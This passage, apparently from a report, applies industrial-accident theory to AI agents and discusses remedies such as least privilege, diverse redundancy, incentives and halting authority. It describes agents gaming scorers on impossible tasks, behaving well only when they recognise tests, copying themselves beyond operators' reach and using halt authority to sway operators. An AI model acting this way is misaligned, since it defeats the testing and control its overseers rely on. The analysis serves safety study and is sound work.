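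AI agents and water behind a dam can both change course when something blocks them, but agents can also accept a loss now for an advantage later. Some of OpenAI's agents did so when they risked their own attempts in order to inform the others. Because water can't do this, it rises until it spills over the lowest point, and an engineer can calculate where that will be.

Cutting off the input is still a powerful remedy for agents, because they need computers to run. Activity on OpenAI's message board dropped sharply when many runs ended together. But stopping one group of agents does not prevent the next group from using what the first left behind, as later agents did with the accounts in AISI's test. An agent that copied itself to computers its operators do not control would be harder to stop, because the operators would have to find the copies before they could switch them off.

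An agent differs most from Perrow's systems in how much a full picture would help the operators. At Three Mile Island, a single gauge for the water level in the core might have been enough to save the reactor. A person playing Go against AlphaGo can see every stone on the board and still lose, because seeing the position doesn't tell them what a better opponent will do. A full picture of an AI agent would include the model itself, and engineers could run a copy to see how it behaves. But its behaviour depends on how people and other agents respond to it, and with ten possible responses at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. Perrow's systems also have too many combinations to check, though theirs are combinations of faults rather than moves.

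Slack helps operators by giving them time to think, but an agent that keeps working can use that time too. An hour's delay gives an agent that makes one attempt a second 3,600 more attempts. A pause therefore has to stop the agent as well as the process it is disturbing. The five-second pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2010 did this for the contract it covered, because it stopped both programs and people from trading it.

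Goal pursuit does more than add complexity and tighten coupling. Unlike a refinery or network, an agent tries alternatives when it is blocked, and a full picture of the system gives its operators little help. These differences are small for a weak agent that soon runs out of alternatives, and they grow with the agent's ability to plan.

### How an agent exploits complexity

The evidence best fits a mixed view, in which goal pursuit is a new mechanism but does much of its damage through complexity and coupling. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong aims, from systemic risks, which can arise without any single system behaving badly. They expect most real cases to combine several causes. The Hugging Face attack combined them in this way, as a shared package store brought the agents together and their pursuit of a goal gave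 them a use for it.

A system accident needs several faults to coincide, which happens only occasionally in a complex plant, but an agent can cause those faults deliberately. The hypothetical plant with 1,000 parts and about 50 dangerous pairs had a 1.8% chance of an accident in a year. If an agent could make any two parts fail at will and tried pairs in random order, one a second, it would find a dangerous pair after about 9,800 attempts on average, or in less than three hours.

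Now suppose engineers remove nine-tenths of the dangerous pairs, leaving five. The yearly chance of an accident by coincidence falls to about 0.2%, which many owners would consider a great success. But the agent still finds one of the five within about 23 hours on average, so making the pairs rare gives poor protection against a search.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. In the example, engineers with a good simulator could find and remove all 50 pairs. But an agent working on the real plant could also find interactions that were missing from the simulator, and an attacker needs only one dangerous route that the defenders haven't closed.

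The mixed view claims that an agent is more dangerous in a complex system, because the system offers it more routes and the operators are less likely to notice which one it has taken. Neither complexity nor an agent is always necessary for loss of control. The robot in the chalk circle faces a single, simple barrier, and the agents in AISI's test already had open access to the internet, so they did not need to find a hidden connection. The outages at AT&T and AWS happened without any agent.

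This claim could be wrong. If laboratories isolate their agents properly and similar incidents nearly stop, Khlaaf's explanation was mostly right and goal pursuit mattered less than it seemed. If incidents continue in simple, well-separated environments, goal pursuit can cause them without much complexity. More searches like Anthropic's, which covered 141,006 test runs, could settle this if laboratories run them after changing their environments and publish the results.

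### Which remedies carry over

Remedies that reduce what a system can do carry over best to AI agents. Kletz advised chemical companies to keep less of a dangerous substance on site, and least privilege applies the same idea to passwords and network connections. Carlsmith suggests building specialised systems, since an AI that searches for cancer treatments does not need to be good at hacking or persuasion. He also suggests short-term objectives, which give systems less reason to gather resources for later. He expects commercial pressure to work against both, because general-purpose agents that can manage long projects are more useful; designers choose tight coupling for much the same reason.

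Redundancy gives less protection against an agent than against chance failures. Two barriers protect against chance failures if they don't fail at the same time, but to stop an agent, they also can't be vulnerable to the same methods. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recommends combining diverse models so that no single model's errors become critical. That should help against an agent too, but the models need to be more diverse than for ordinary errors, because the agent can search for a weakness they share.

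Repairs after an incident also become less reliable than they were on the ARPANET. An operator who blocks an agent's route should expect it to try others, and should watch the ones it is most likely to try next. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about catastrophic risks in general. Closing one path reduces the danger from that path, but we know little about the total danger until somebody has examined the others.

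Testing loses the most value, because an agent may behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent would misbehave once in 1,000 tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, the same 3,000 tests have only a 3% chance. More tests of the same kind help very little, while tests that the agent cannot tell from real work help a great deal. Engineers have never had to worry that a pressure vessel would behave differently because it was being tested, although regulators have often had that worry about the vessel's owner.

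Goal pursuit also makes a new kind of remedy possible, which is to offer the system incentives. People control one another this way, but it would not work on a boiler. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This works even though Bob does not share his employer's aims, but it would fail if he were good enough at hacking or avoiding detection.

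Incentives of this kind might have helped at OpenAI, where most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. If the test had given full credit for correctly reporting that a task had no solution, many of them would have had less reason to ask for help or study the scorer. But an agent might then report that hard tasks were impossible, so somebody would have to check its reports.

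The habits of high reliability organisations can be applied to AI agents only to the extent that people have time to use them. Dietterich wants every organisation that uses AI for risky work to study near misses and to let anyone halt operations. Agents that act within seconds leave little time for this, which is why OpenAI now wants safeguards that work at the agents' speed. But automatic safeguards bring back the problem Bainbridge described, that operators get out of practice.

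Dietterich argues that people should not use AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. He compares two uses of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, or 91% of all alarms. Staff who have time to check each alarm can use such a system safely, but a single officer with a body camera cannot when facing somebody who may be armed.

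He also suggests that AI systems should watch their human colleagues for complacency and overconfidence, and have the authority to halt operations when they detect either. If the system has no aims of its own, this authority is like the sailor's right to call off a landing on an aircraft carrier, since stopping is usually the safer choice. But an agent that pursues a goal could also use it to influence its operators, who would have to consider what the agent might gain by stopping them.
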